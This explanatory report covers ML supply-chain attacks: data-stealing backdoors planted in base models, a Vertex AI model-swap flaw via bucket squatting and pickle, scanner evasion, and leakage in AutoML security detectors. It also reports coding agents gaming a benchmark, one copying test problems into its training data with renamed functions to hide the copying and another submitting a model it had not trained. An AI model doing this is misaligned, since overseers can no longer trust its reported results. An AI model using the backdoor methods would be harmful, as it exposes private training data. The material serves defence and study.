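A supplier can also tamper with a base model to steal the data later used to fine-tune it. In the attack by Song and colleagues described earlier, the supplier's code hid training data in the model. Feng and Tramèr showed that a supplier can do this by tampering only with the model's parameters, even when the victim runs ordinary, trusted training code.

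They build "data traps" into the base model. A trap is a unit that calculates

h = max(0, w·x + b),

where x is an input, and w and b are parameters chosen so that very few inputs switch it on. When one does, training changes the parameters by

change in w = −η × g × x and change in b = −η × g,

where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to h. Dividing the first change by the second gives x, so an attacker who knows the original parameters can read the training example from the finished model.

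Suppose a trap starts with w = (1, 1) and b = −1, and a patient's record is (0.3, 0.8). The record switches the trap on because 0.3 + 0.8 − 1 is above zero. If η × g is 1, training changes w to (0.7, 0.2) and b to −2. Dividing the change in w, (−0.3, −0.8), by the change in b, −1, recovers the record exactly. If all inputs are between 0 and 1, the trap's highest possible value is now 0.7 + 0.2 − 2, which is negative, so the trap can never switch on again and later training can't overwrite the stolen record.

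The trap closes only if g is large and positive. The attacker arranges this by connecting the trap to the output through a very large weight, so that switching the trap on produces an essentially random prediction. If the prediction is wrong, the trap closes. With C classes, the probability of a wrong prediction is 1 − 1/C, which is 99% for 100 classes but only 50% for a yes-or-no task like the clinic's. A trap that fails to close keeps switching on and can ruin the model, so the attack works much better on tasks with many classes.

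Feng and Tramèr used traps in the widely used models ViT (images) and BERT (text) and recovered dozens of training examples across several tasks. The recovered images were grey and coarse but recognisable, and some of the recovered sentences were nearly perfect. The attacker needed white-box access to the fine-tuned model. The traps took up space in the model and lowered its accuracy, although a supplier could compensate by releasing a larger model. These results come from training runs in which the model didn't break down. The victims used full fine-tuning, and Feng and Tramèr left LoRA to future work.

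Attackers with only black-box access could recover a training image from a small, simple network in fewer than 10,000 queries. They could also build a trap for one chosen record and then tell with certainty whether the victim had trained on it.

Many developers who use differential privacy choose a weak guarantee, such as ε = 8, because they assume that real attackers learn much less than the guarantee allows. A guarantee this weak ensures very little privacy by itself, so they rely almost entirely on that assumption. In tests of the second attack on image classifiers, a tampered base model leaked nearly as much as the guarantee permitted. The guarantee still held, but a developer who doesn't trust the base model can't rely on the assumption and needs a much smaller ε.

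### Stealing patients' messages with a hidden instruction

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs*, stole far more data and needed only black-box access. Their target was the set of questions or requests in the fine-tuning data, which for the clinic's assistant would be the patients' messages. The attack works in three steps:

1. Before releasing the base model, the supplier trains it to obey a secret instruction. The instruction asks for a question from the training data that begins with a certain word, and the correct response is to repeat one exactly. If no question began with that word, the model must say so.
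2. The clinic fine-tunes the model on messages and replies. If the training software calculates the loss on the messages as well as the replies, the model learns to predict the messages too.
3. The supplier sends the secret instruction to the clinic's finished assistant, which now tends to repeat patients' messages instead of the supplier's original examples.

Any model trained in this way memorises some of the messages but does not normally repeat them in its replies. The secret instruction prompts it to do so, and this behaviour survives fine-tuning.

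The researchers tested four models with between 3 billion and 32 billion parameters, each fine-tuned on 5,000 examples. They recovered up to 76.3% of the questions word for word without knowing how any of them began. When they knew all the opening words, they recovered up to 94.9% from the largest model. These are the best results, and others were much lower. In one comparison on a 7-billion-parameter model, the backdoor raised the share recovered from 9% to 40%.

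The attacker also gets many outputs that are partly or wholly invented. To measure this, Zhang and colleagues calculated

match ratio = 2 × length of the shared opening / (length of the real question + length of the output).

If both are ten words long and the first six words agree, the ratio is 0.6. The average for backdoored models was between 0.2 and 0.5. Real questions tended to recur, which helps an attacker identify them. The attack also takes many queries. The researchers collected 2,000 outputs for each opening word, so trying the 50 most common words could take 100,000 queries. The clinic might notice that many queries if it kept logs or limited each user's messages.

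A suspicious developer could ask the base model to repeat its training data and see whether it does so unusually well. This test worked when the secret instruction was in plain English, because similar requests also produced a lot of training data. It failed when the supplier instead used a nonsense phrase beginning "abc ijk xyz". The supplier could still recover 36% of the questions with that phrase, but a plain request recovered only 6%, about the same as from a clean model. Longer training could make the theft easier. Differential privacy reduced the theft but often made the model much less useful.

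The best defence may be to change one training setting so that the loss is calculated only on the replies. Zhang and colleagues trace the attack to calculating the loss on the questions, which was the default in version 0.15.1 of TRL, a popular library for fine-tuning language models. The change should remove most of the memorisation that the attack exploits, although a reply that repeats a patient's details could still leak them. Someone who reads the training script can check this setting, but the clinic's manager would probably not know that it matters.

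### Whether users check where a model came from

Another paper on the same type of attack, also called *Privacy Backdoors* (2024), recommends that suppliers publish checksums. A checksum is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. Comparing checksums would expose a tampered copy of a well-known model, but not an attack by the original supplier.

Developers seem to do few checks on the models they reuse. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) tracked 16,977 models on Hugging Face that a security scanner had flagged. Of these, 22% were mentioned in at least one GitHub project, and the researchers found 419 models that other people had fine-tuned from flagged ones. They also looked for common patterns in how 1,156 program files used these models, and none of the patterns included a check on the model's origin.

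The scanner looks for suspicious architectures and for files that could run code when loaded, whatever their author intended. It would probably miss a backdoor that exists only in the parameter values, like those of Boisvert and colleagues.

### When a coding agent chooses the model and the data

A coding agent can make all these choices for the user. In *PostTrainBench*, Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave agents ten hours on one processor to improve a small base language model's score on a benchmark. The agents found their own data and wrote their own training code. Nearly all their methods were forms of supervised fine-tuning, usually with TRL or a similar library, so a risky default in one library could affect many users. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex almost always used LoRA, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro used full fine-tuning about two-thirds of the time. The user's choice of agent could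 therefore determine whether the conditions for Feng and Tramèr's traps are met.

The researchers told the agents not to train on the benchmark's test questions. A language model that audited the runs still raised 23 flags for contaminated training data across five agents. Claude Opus 4.6, which had the highest overall score, received 12 flags in 84 runs. In one case it copied test problems into the training data and changed the function names, which made the copying harder to spot. Another agent, Kimi K2.5, failed to train a working model and submitted one that the base model's supplier had already fine-tuned. The auditor may have made mistakes, but some agents described what they were doing in code comments.

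The clinic's manager would see only a high score in cases like these. Newer agents are much better at the task itself. In March 2026, the best agent averaged 23% across four base models. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports that by November, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 36% on one of those models, while the supplier's own fine-tuned version scored 45%. These scores don't show whether newer agents break the rules less often.

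An agent can also produce a misleading score without breaking any rule. *LeakBench* (Bao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to predict which hospital patients would die. The data included facts that nobody knows at admission, such as the length of the stay and the procedures performed. A model that uses them looks accurate in tests but can't work for a patient who has just arrived.

When the researchers asked only for the best score, GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek V4.1-Flash each used this future information in all ten runs. When the researchers told them to predict at the time of admission, neither used it in any run. In a smaller test, Claude Fable 5.1 did not use it either time. Older models followed the instruction less reliably. In August 2026, an earlier DeepSeek model used the information anyway in nine runs out of ten and GPT-4o in four, though full records of those runs are not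 available.

A simple program that added whichever column most improved the score also chose the future information every time, so language models are not the root of this problem. In a test on 430,731 real hospital admissions, using the future information raised the model's AUC by only 0.07 but raised a measure that focuses on rare outcomes by 0.38. Someone who looked only at the AUC could miss how misleading the result was.

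Bao and colleagues fixed the problem by recording when each column becomes available and rejecting any that come too late. A filter that looked for suspicious column names failed when they renamed the columns. The clinic's manager may be able to do this check better than a specialist, because she knows when her staff fill in each column.

Other evidence on how agents handle data is thinner. *SemPipes* (2026) gives examples of code from two systems, AIDE and CatDB, that prepared the training and test data together, but describes its own investigation as superficial. If an agent filled the clinic's blank ages with an average over all 20,000 rows, the score would barely change, but other kinds of shared preparation can affect it more. *MLE-STAR* (2025) describes an agent with a built-in checker for such mistakes. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) tested the agent The AI Scientist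 v2 for several kinds of test-data leakage and found none.

Agents also choose software packages. Twist and Zhang (2025), in *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, examined 26,760 code changes proposed by agents and found that only 1.3% added a new package. Three-quarters of those specified a version, which makes results easier to reproduce. But a fixed version may be out of date or have known flaws, and *YUL* (2026) describes a tool that forces agents to use the latest version. Agents sometimes ask for packages that don't exist, and Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, note that different models invent the same names, so an attacker can register a likely name in advance. Web search helps agents avoid inventing names. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026) found that four models that usually began with a search invented the address of a recent code repository in at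 most 8% of runs.

These package studies, like most research on security flaws in agents' code, cover software in general. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites an analysis of 7,703 files attributed to AI tools, which found at least one detectable weakness in 12.1% of them. No published study seems to measure how often agents load model files unsafely or make mistakes in privacy code. If the clinic asked an agent for a differentially private model, the manager would have no good estimate of how likely the promised ε was to be correct.

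## The 2026 flaw that let outsiders replace uploaded models on Google Cloud

Even if a model has no backdoor in its parameters, an attacker can replace its file as it moves from the computer that trained it to the one that serves it. The attacker then doesn't need to tamper with the data, the training code or the base model. *Pickle in the Middle* (Hadad, 2026) showed how an outsider could have done this on Google's Vertex AI platform without a password or any access to the victim's account. Hadad published the flaw on 16 June 2026, after Google had fixed it.

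The flaw was in the Vertex AI software development kit (SDK) for Python, a package that lets programs send commands to the platform. The clinic's manager would probably never use the SDK herself, but a coding agent could easily write a script that uses it.

### How the swap worked

When a user uploads a model from their own computer, the SDK first copies it to a bucket, a named storage area in Google's cloud, and Google's service then collects it from there. Users could choose the bucket, but if they didn't, the SDK built a name from the project's ID and the region. A project with the ID "my-clinic" in the region "us-central1" would get the bucket name "my-clinic-vertex-staging-us-central1".

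No two buckets in Google Cloud can have the same name, even if they belong to different customers. The SDK checked whether a bucket with the expected name existed and created one if it didn't. If the bucket did exist, the SDK used it without checking who owned it. Project IDs are often public, so an attacker could work out the name and create the bucket first, a trick known as bucket squatting. The rest of the attack went as follows:

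1. The attacker sets the bucket's permissions so that anyone logged in to Google Cloud can read from it and add files to it. The victim's SDK and Google's service both need this access.
2. The attacker sets up a small program that runs whenever a file arrives in the bucket.
3. The victim uploads a model, and the SDK sends it to the attacker's bucket.
4. The attacker's program replaces the model with a malicious file.
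5. Google's service reads the malicious file, and the victim deploys it.

The attacker had about two and a half seconds to make the swap, which is too short for a person but long enough for a program. Hadad recorded these times in a test:

| Time after upload | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The model (601 bytes) arrives in the attacker's bucket |
| 0.8 seconds | The attacker's program detects it |
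| 1.4 seconds | The program replaces it with a malicious file (2,945 bytes) |
| 2.5 seconds | Google's service reads the malicious file |

An attacker who lost this race would still have white-box access to the victim's model, because the SDK had already delivered a copy. If the model was a type that stores its training rows, such as a nearest-neighbour model, the attacker would also have some or all of the clinic's patient records.

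The attack worked only if the victim hadn't named a bucket and the default bucket didn't already exist in that region. If a project already owned its default bucket, nobody else could take the name. The people most at risk were therefore newcomers who accepted the defaults, as many users of automated pipelines do.

The victim would have seen an ordinary upload and deployment. The bucket would have been missing from the victim's list of buckets, but few people would look for one that the software manages. The victim might notice a malicious file that only stole credentials, because it would fail to make predictions. A careful attacker could avoid this by including the victim's real model in the replacement.

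### Why loading a model can run a program

The swap was so damaging because of pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding an object, which Python follows when it loads the file. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls such formats code-based, as opposed to data-based formats, which hold only values in a fixed layout.

The instructions in a pickle file can import a function and call it with any input. Normally, these functions might rebuild a decision tree, but an attacker can write instructions that import the function for running operating-system commands and give it a command. The command runs before the software can check whether the file contains a model. Hadad's test used joblib, a common pickle-based tool for saving Python models.

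When Google's server loaded the malicious file, the attacker's code requested the server's access token, a temporary credential, from an internal Google service and sent it to the attacker. The token gave access to the files of other models in the same tenant project, the area that Google runs on a customer's behalf. Hadad found a complete neural network there. With the token, the attacker could also list every dataset and table in the victim's BigQuery database and see who had access to them. Hadad reports seeing the names of tables but doesn't report reading their contents. A hospital's table names alone might reveal that it is studying a particular disease.

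### How far Google's records support the account

Hadad works at Unit 42, part of Palo Alto Networks, which sells cloud security products. *Pickle in the Middle* recommends several of those products. The company has an interest in making such flaws sound serious, but Google's records confirm the paper's central claim.

Hadad reported the flaw on 5 March 2026. According to Google Cloud's *Changelog* for the SDK, version 1.144.0, released on 31 March, made automatically created bucket names "less predictable", and version 1.148.0, released on 15 April, added a check of who owns the bucket to address bucket squatting. Google's records don't confirm the 2.5-second window or what the stolen token could reach, so those details come only from Unit 42's tests.

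Hadad names versions 1.139.0 and 1.140.0, the two that Unit 42 tested, as affected. Google's list shows no related fix in versions 1.141.0 to 1.143.0, so those were probably vulnerable too.

No real attack is known, and Unit 42 said it had seen none in the wild, according to The Hacker News. This is moderately reassuring, but a security company sees only part of what happens on Google's platform. Google could search more thoroughly for buckets that carry one customer's project ID but belong to another customer, but neither its changelog nor its bulletins mention such a search.

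The flaw was in software on users' computers, so Google couldn't fix it for them. A script that a coding agent wrote in early March that fixed the SDK's version at 1.140.0 would still be vulnerable today. The Hacker News advises checking notebooks and automated training jobs as well as live services. Ordinary security alerts may miss this flaw because many rely on CVE numbers, the standard public identifiers for security flaws. The Hacker News found no CVE for it, and Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* for the platform still didn't list it in late October 2026.

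The bulletins do list a very similar flaw from earlier in the year, CVE-2026-2473, in Vertex AI Experiments, a tool for tracking training runs. Predictable bucket names again let outsiders steal models, poison them and run code. Google fixed the flaw in version 1.133.0 of the SDK. Google Cloud's *Changelog* shows that this version, released on 8 January, began requiring users to choose a storage location when saving a model to an experiment. Google had therefore removed a guessable default from one part of the SDK two months before Hadad reported the same mistake in another part.

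To find the flaw, Hadad used a language model to search the SDK's code for places where a user's project details determined the name of a cloud resource. An attacker could run the same kind of search.

### Earlier findings on the same platform

In November 2024, Unit 42's *ModeLeak* described two other ways to get far more access on Vertex AI than a user should have. One used a custom job, which is training code that a user runs on Google's computers. The job ran under a service agent, an account that Google manages. By default, this account could read, change and delete everything in the project's storage and read all its database tables. An employee with permission only to start training jobs could therefore reach all the organisation's data on the platform.

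The other began with a malicious model that someone had downloaded from a public library and deployed. The server's account had broad read-only access, which the researchers used to copy every other model deployed in the project. They also copied adapters, the extra parameters that fine-tuning adds to a language model, although Google had disabled the export button for those models.

Unit 42 reported that Google had fixed both problems. But the token Hadad stole in 2026 belonged to an account with the same name, "custom-online-prediction", which could still read other models in the tenant project. Google may have blocked the specific attacks described in *ModeLeak* without separating each model's files from the rest.

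Unit 42's *Double Agents*, from 2026, examined AI agents that customers run on Vertex AI. The researchers deployed an agent with a tool that revealed the agent's credentials. These gave read access to all the storage in the customer's project, even though the agent didn't need it. The researchers also downloaded some of Google's private software, but Google confirmed that the credentials couldn't alter it.

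The agent's token was also broad enough to cover Gmail, Google Drive and Google Calendar, and customers couldn't narrow it. But an agent would also need separate permission to open anyone's mail or files, which Google doesn't grant by default. Google responded mainly by explaining the permissions more clearly in its documentation and advising customers to replace the default account with one of their own.

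These flaws involve different technical mistakes, such as a missing ownership check or an overly powerful account, but they all arose because Google chose defaults that let everything work at the first attempt. A ready-made bucket name saves the user from choosing one, and an account that can read everything never fails for lack of permission. In Hadad's attack, the guessable bucket name let the attacker swap one model file, and the server's broad account then let the attacker use that file to reach other models.

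Automation of the model-building itself played no part, although a specialist was more likely to know that the bucket setting existed.

### File formats that can't run code

Formats such as Safetensors store a model's parameters without any code. If Google's server had accepted only files like these, the attacker's code wouldn't have run, but the attacker could still have swapped the model for one with a backdoor in its parameters.

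Many developers still use pickle. *PickleBall* (2025) found that 21% of the models in popular Hugging Face repositories were available only in that format, and that monthly downloads of pickle models were rising. Qin and colleagues found pickle files in 929 (9.3%) of 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. The two studies counted different things, but the lower figure for new repositories suggests that pickle is becoming less common. Still, one of the files Qin and colleagues found had 7.2 million downloads a month, and the publishers included OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM.

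Changing format is easier for some models than for others. A neural network's parameters are plain arrays of numbers, which Safetensors handles well. A model like the clinic's may combine preprocessing steps with hundreds of decision trees, and pickle can save the whole model with one command.

*Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw from early 2025 in .keras, a model format meant to be safe. A malicious file could run any code when someone loaded it, even with the software's "safe mode" switched on. Some of Hugging Face's scanners still missed such files weeks after the flaw became public.

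Some models also come with their own Python files because their design is too unusual for standard software to rebuild. These files run only if the user changes one setting, but they then have the same access to the computer as any other program the user starts, whatever format the parameters are in. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) examined about 45,000 repositories with such code on five platforms and found that developers widely relied on unsafe defaults.

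A compromise is to keep pickle but let it call only functions on an approved list. Qin and colleagues report that one such loader, PickleBall, rejected 51 of 252 harmless models, including most of those from YOLO, a popular family of image models. Users who can't load a model they need are likely to turn the protection off. Nguyen and colleagues found that developers who used flagged models often bypassed safety settings.

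### Scanning for malicious files

Malicious files are rare in public model libraries. Digregorio and colleagues loaded 77,974 model files from Hugging Face in a controlled environment and watched what each one did to the computer. They flagged 23, about one in 3,400, and confirmed by hand that all were malicious. Some ran system commands, and others opened a connection that would let an attacker control the machine. The true number may be higher, because the researchers left out 10,815 files that needed extra software and tested only loading, so they would have missed code that runs only when the model makes its first prediction.

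Most scanners look for risky functions in a file without running it. Qin and colleagues tested three on files they had checked by hand. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, wrongly flagged 177 of 697 harmless files (25%), and Fickling wrongly flagged nearly all of them. ModelScan raised few false alarms but couldn't process about 30% of the files.

The scanners also missed attacks. A pickle file can refer to a function by a number, which Python looks up in a register. Qin and colleagues made files that first changed the register, so that a harmless-looking number referred to the function that runs system commands. ModelScan passed these files as safe. None of the three scanners could read seven malicious files that earlier researchers had packaged in unusual ways, but machine-learning software would have opened them.

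Hugging Face had labelled 21 files in the popular new repositories "unsafe", but all 21 turned out to be harmless. ModelScan also flagged all 21. More than 1,200 public applications use models flagged in Nguyen and colleagues' study, but these false alarms cast some doubt on how dangerous those models are, because the company behind ModelScan also compiled the study's list of flagged models.

DITTO, Qin and colleagues' own scanner, works out what a pickle file would do without running the risky steps. A language model then checks whether those steps make sense for rebuilding a model. In a test on 959 harmless and 92 malicious files, DITTO caught every malicious file and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the harmless ones.

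Even at this error rate, most alarms would be false, because malicious files are so rare. If DITTO performed equally well on the files that Digregorio and colleagues tested, it would flag the 23 malicious ones and about 550 harmless ones, so only 4% of its alarms would be real. A specialist could review 570 files, especially since DITTO explains each decision, but PickleScan's error rate would leave nearly 20,000 to review.

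The timing of a scan also matters. If the clinic had scanned its model before uploading it to Vertex AI, the scan would have found nothing wrong, because the attacker replaced the file afterwards. Only a scan by Google's service, just before it loaded the model, could have caught the swap.

### Signatures and narrower permissions

The ownership check in version 1.148.0 stops bucket squatting during uploads, but it can't protect a user who downloads a malicious model and deploys it. Digital signatures cover more cases. *Sentry* (2025) describes Sigstore, a widely used system in which the publisher logs in to an existing account to prove their identity, signs the file, and records the signature in a log that others can consult. Any later change to the file makes the signature invalid.

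A standard for signing models now exists, and *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that NVIDIA uses it for the models in its public catalogue. But checking the signature when a server downloads a model is still a manual step. If the clinic had signed its model but Google's server hadn't checked the signature, the swap would still have worked.

Developers also tend to sign only part of what they release. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that changes the unsigned templates and settings around a model without altering its signed parameters. Signing the whole package and checking it each time the model runs would prevent this attack, but would not protect against a dishonest publisher.

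Narrower permissions limit what malicious code can reach, though they don't keep it out. If the account behind each model could read only that model's files, Hadad's stolen token would have been much less useful. Unit 42 advised restricting who can deploy models and testing new ones well away from live systems, according to SC Media's report on *ModeLeak*. A company with a security team can do both. To narrow the permissions, the clinic's manager would have to learn that the default account exists and work out which permissions her model needs, and if she left one out, the model might stop working. Google is in a much better position to make an account with narrow permissions the default.

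## AutoML tools used to build intrusion and malware detectors

Security teams use machine learning to detect network intrusions, malware, and phishing sites, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. An AutoML tool can build such a detector from a table of labelled examples and report that it is 99% accurate. If the score is misleading, attackers can get past the detector without tampering with the pipeline.

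### Eight tools on the same security data

Saad, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *AutoML in Cybersecurity*, ran eight open-source AutoML tools on public security datasets. They used the default or recommended settings, trained on 75% of each dataset unless it came with its own split, and stopped any run that lasted longer than two days. Seventy of the 72 runs finished. The study lists 11 datasets, but its main comparison covers nine.

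Each detector's score was its balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of attacks it detected and the share of harmless cases it did not flag. Random guessing would average 50%.

| Dataset | Task | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNSW-NB15 | Network intrusion | 98.0% (TPOT) | 99.5% (PyCaret) |
| UCI Phishing Websites | Phishing | 91.3% (H2O) | 96.7% (MLJAR) |
| EMBER2018 | Windows malware | 87.9% (TPOT) | 93.6% (FLAML) |
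| Bot-IoT | Botnet traffic | 67.8% (AutoKeras) | 100% (Auto-ViML) |
| CICAndMal2017 | Ransomware | 51.4% (FLAML) | 100% (AutoGluon) |

No tool was best on every dataset. FLAML had the highest score on Windows malware but was little better than guessing on ransomware. Someone who tried only FLAML on the ransomware data might conclude that the problem was too hard for machine learning.

The choice of measure also mattered. On the botnet data, AutoGluon's model had an accuracy of 99.99% but a balanced accuracy of only 78%. It must therefore have classified nearly every case in the common class correctly, but only about 56% of cases in the rare one.

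PyCaret had the best average, 94.2%, but it didn't finish the ransomware dataset, which was the hardest. Its reported balanced accuracy of 97.5% on fake reviews also can't be right, because that would require an ordinary accuracy of at least 95%, and the study reports that no tool exceeded 88.5% on that dataset. With a score of about 88% there, PyCaret's average would fall below MLJAR's on the eight datasets that both finished. Saad and colleagues also preferred MLJAR, though its lead was statistically significant only over AutoKeras and H2O.

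A beginner would probably get worse results than these. The researchers had to clean the data and turn it into tables themselves, because most of the tools offered little help with this.

### How the tools compare with specialists

Some studies find that AutoML does as well as specialists or better. *Man versus Machine* (Purwanto, Pal and colleagues, 2021) compared six tools with hand-built models on ten phishing datasets. The tools did better on the complex tasks, such as separating phishing sites from legitimate ones with similar features. But they needed labelled data and couldn't update a finished model with new examples, so the researchers still wanted phishing experts involved.

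Rare attacks are harder for AutoML tools to handle. *Evaluation of AutoML Frameworks for IDS under Imbalanced Data Conditions* (Silva, Vilas Boas and de Figueiredo, 2026) tested nine tools on NSL-KDD, a set of network records with four categories of attack. The rarest category, in which an ordinary user gains administrator rights, had 52 examples among about 126,000 training rows. The study used macro-F1, which averages the F1 score over all categories, so the rarest counts as much as the most common.

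The tools scored between 48% and 66%, while the best three hand-built models scored between 69% and 71%. PyCaret, the best tool, beat a specialist's deep-learning model, which scored 59%. The comparison favours the specialists, who had tailored their models to this dataset. Their results came from earlier papers. Most of the tools can compensate for rare categories, but only AutoGluon and H2O do so automatically, according to Silva and colleagues.

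The gap was wider for recognising people by their typing rhythm, where a model has to learn from one person's typing and reject everyone else's. Only H2O and PyCaret supported this task in the study by Saad and colleagues. They reached balanced accuracies of 75% and 86%, compared with accuracies above 95% for published hand-built models.

### Columns that give away the answer

Target leakage occurs when a training column contains information that won't exist when the model has to make its prediction. The coding agents that used a patient's length of stay to predict death at admission made this mistake. It is just as easy to make in security. Suppose the clinic wants to detect stolen staff passwords and exports these past logins:

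| Login | Failed attempts in the previous hour | Password reset within a day | Attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | No | No |
| 2 | 1 | No | No |
| 3 | 4 | No | No |
| 4 | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | 6 | Yes | Yes |
| 6 | 1 | Yes | Yes |

A rule that flags four or more failed attempts is right about four of the six logins. A rule that flags password resets is right about all six, so an AutoML tool would choose it. But staff reset those passwords because they had discovered the attacks. When a new login arrives, nobody has reset the password yet, so the reset column always contains "No" and the detector misses every attack. If only 1% of logins are attacks, the detector will still be 99% accurate.

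AutoGluon's perfect score on ransomware had a similar cause. The data included a timestamp for each network event, which AutoGluon converted into a number that its model relied on heavily. When Saad and colleagues removed the timestamp column, the score fell from 100% to 87%. They don't explain why the time was so informative, but the people who made the dataset probably recorded ransomware and harmless traffic in different sessions. Unlike the password reset, a timestamp is available when the detector has to decide, but it doesn't help classify future traffic.

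The researchers became suspicious because no other tool scored above 79% on the same data. A user who ran only AutoGluon would have seen a score of 100% and had nothing to compare it with.

### Test data too similar to the training data

One network attack can produce thousands of nearly identical connections. A random split puts some of them in the training data and others in the test data, so a model can pass the test by recognising an attack it has already seen. *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Campos, 2026) lists many near-perfect results from studies that used simple data splits, including a decision tree with 100% accuracy on UNSW-NB15.

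Campos repeated some of these studies and then held out whole attack campaigns, or whole days if the data didn't identify campaigns. The stricter tests showed that poor train-test splits had frequently inflated the scores. Models also performed poorly on data from a closely related source.

Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, measured how much different kinds of similarity matter. Zaro used a corrected version of the popular CIC-IDS2017 dataset and first removed nearly a fifth of its connections, which were exact duplicates or had conflicting labels. Zaro then set the detectors to raise a false alarm on about 1% of harmless connections. The table gives the share of attack connections the detectors caught.

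| Model | Random split | Earlier data for training, later for testing | Attack family absent from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 100.0% | 99.5% | 76.2% |
| XGBoost | 100.0% | 99.8% | 40.2% |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 96.2% | 25.8% |

Splitting the data by date made little difference, but leaving out a whole family of attacks made a very large difference. *BRIDGE and TCH-Net* (2026) reports the same pattern for attacks on internet-connected devices. The F1 score fell by only 0.009 with a split by date, but was 0.27 lower on average when the test data came from a dataset the model hadn't trained on. A detector can therefore pass a test on later data and still miss new kinds of attack. A random forest and XGBoost also tied on the random split, so a leaderboard based on that split would not have shown that one caught almost twice as many unfamiliar attacks as the other.

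Malware detectors can learn shortcuts from harmless files too. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, tested a network that reads a program's raw bytes. It caught 99.9% of malware at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. When Canale left harmless programs built with Microsoft's compiler out of the training data but included them in the test, the network caught no malware, even at a false-alarm rate of 1%. It had learned to recognise the software that built the harmless programs. A tree-based model that used features of the files' structure still caught 99%.

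### Conditions that change after deployment

Even a fair test measures a detector's performance only for the period its data came from, because attackers write new malware and ordinary software changes. In *McNdroid*, Kamol, Lopez and colleagues (2026) trained Android malware detectors on apps from 2013 and tested them on later ones. LightGBM, a tree-based model, had an F1 score of 92% on apps from 2014, 40% on those from 2016 and 2017, and an average of 36% on those from 2018 to 2025.

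Regular retraining helped. With one method that picked up to 400 new apps a month for labelling, F1 was 87% for 2016 and 2017 and 71% for the later years, compared with only 52% and 21% with another method. Both methods need someone to supply the labels, which a user who deploys the winning model without maintaining it won't do.

Detectors don't always degrade so quickly. Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025), in *EMBER2024*, trained LightGBM on a year of files in six formats, and it still had an AUC of 0.997 on files from the next 12 weeks. This doesn't contradict the other study, which covers years rather than weeks. A company that retrains every few months on plenty of recent data may have little trouble with gradual change.

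### Opponents who adapt to the detector

*Trident* (2026) cites research showing that malware developers often submit early versions to public scanning services and revise them until no scanner raises an alarm.

Joyce and colleagues collected 6,315 malicious files that about 70 antivirus products had all missed at first. Their detector's AUC fell from 0.997 on the ordinary test to 0.954 on these files, so it ranked a harmless file above a malicious one about 15 times as often. A precision-focused measure fell much further, from 0.997 to 0.572. That drop exaggerates the problem, because the ordinary test had equal numbers of malicious and harmless files, while this one had about 48 harmless files for each malicious one.

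Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection*, measured how much work evasion takes. They used the same phishing dataset as Saad and colleagues. Each website has 30 features, such as the age of its domain, and each feature is marked suspicious (−1), neutral (0) or legitimate (1). The researchers gave every change a cost. Raising an easy feature by one step costs 1 and takes at most a day, while features such as domain age cost 4 per step because they take weeks to change. For each phishing site that a model had caught, a search found

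evasion cost = lowest total cost of changes that make the model answer "legitimate".

The four types of model tested had AUCs between 0.979 and 0.995, but the median evasion cost for all of them was 2, enough to move one easily changed feature from suspicious to legitimate. A budget of 4 was enough for nearly every site to evade detection. About 80% or more of the changes involved three features: where the page's links lead, where its forms send data, and its security certificate (a phishing site can get a valid one for free).

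The result suggests that evasion depends more on the features than on the type of model, although the dataset is old, the costs are estimates, and the researchers changed entries in a table rather than live websites. When Allagan and colleagues kept only eight features, most of them hard to fake, and assumed that attackers couldn't fully fake the hard ones in time, 17% to 19% of the phishing sites could no longer evade the tree-based models. XGBoost's accuracy fell from 96.5% to 90.4%, so a search that ranked models by accuracy would have rejected the safer version.

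Some detectors withstand small changes to attacks. Zaro altered the features of network attacks that an attacker could control, roughly doubling the value of a typical feature, and tree-based models still caught more than 99% of the attacks. An attacker would have more success with a kind of attack missing from the training data.

Saad and colleagues argue that AutoML models are easier to attack than hand-built ones, citing Pang and colleagues' work on neural networks found by automated search. That work is weak support for the claim because it tested image classifiers, whereas the security detectors were mostly tree-based models. Tabular foundation models, which AutoGluon now offers, are not an obvious improvement. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) found that TabPFNv2 and TabICL resisted evasion poorly.

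### What automatic checks catch and miss

Among the tools that Saad and colleagues tested, AutoGluon drops duplicate columns and those with only one value, and PyCaret lets users confirm each column's data type. Neither step would remove a timestamp or a password reset. The researchers also found that the tools lacked ways to handle drift (change after deployment) or hostile inputs. According to *A Grammar of Machine Learning Workflows* (2026), systems such as auto-sklearn restrict which pipelines a search can build, but don't stop anyone from reusing the test data.

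Separate programs offer better warnings. *bioLeak* (2026) describes a package for biomedical data that looks for duplicate rows and for columns that reveal the answer. A scan of single columns should catch the clinic's password resets, because that column alone predicts every attack. It could miss columns that reveal the answer only in combination, and the package's developers say their check for such combinations needs more work. A scan also can't tell a leaked column from a legitimate one that predicts very well.

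Other programs check the code for leakage between training and test data. *LeakageDetector* (2025) is an add-on for a popular code editor that finds and corrects it. Another checker follows test rows through a program and warns if they reach a training step. In a trial on 2,111 public notebooks, 93% of its warnings were correct, though that figure doesn't measure how many cases of leakage it missed. Neither tool would help with the password column, because the code that uses it contains no error. A user without programming experience may also not have any code to check.

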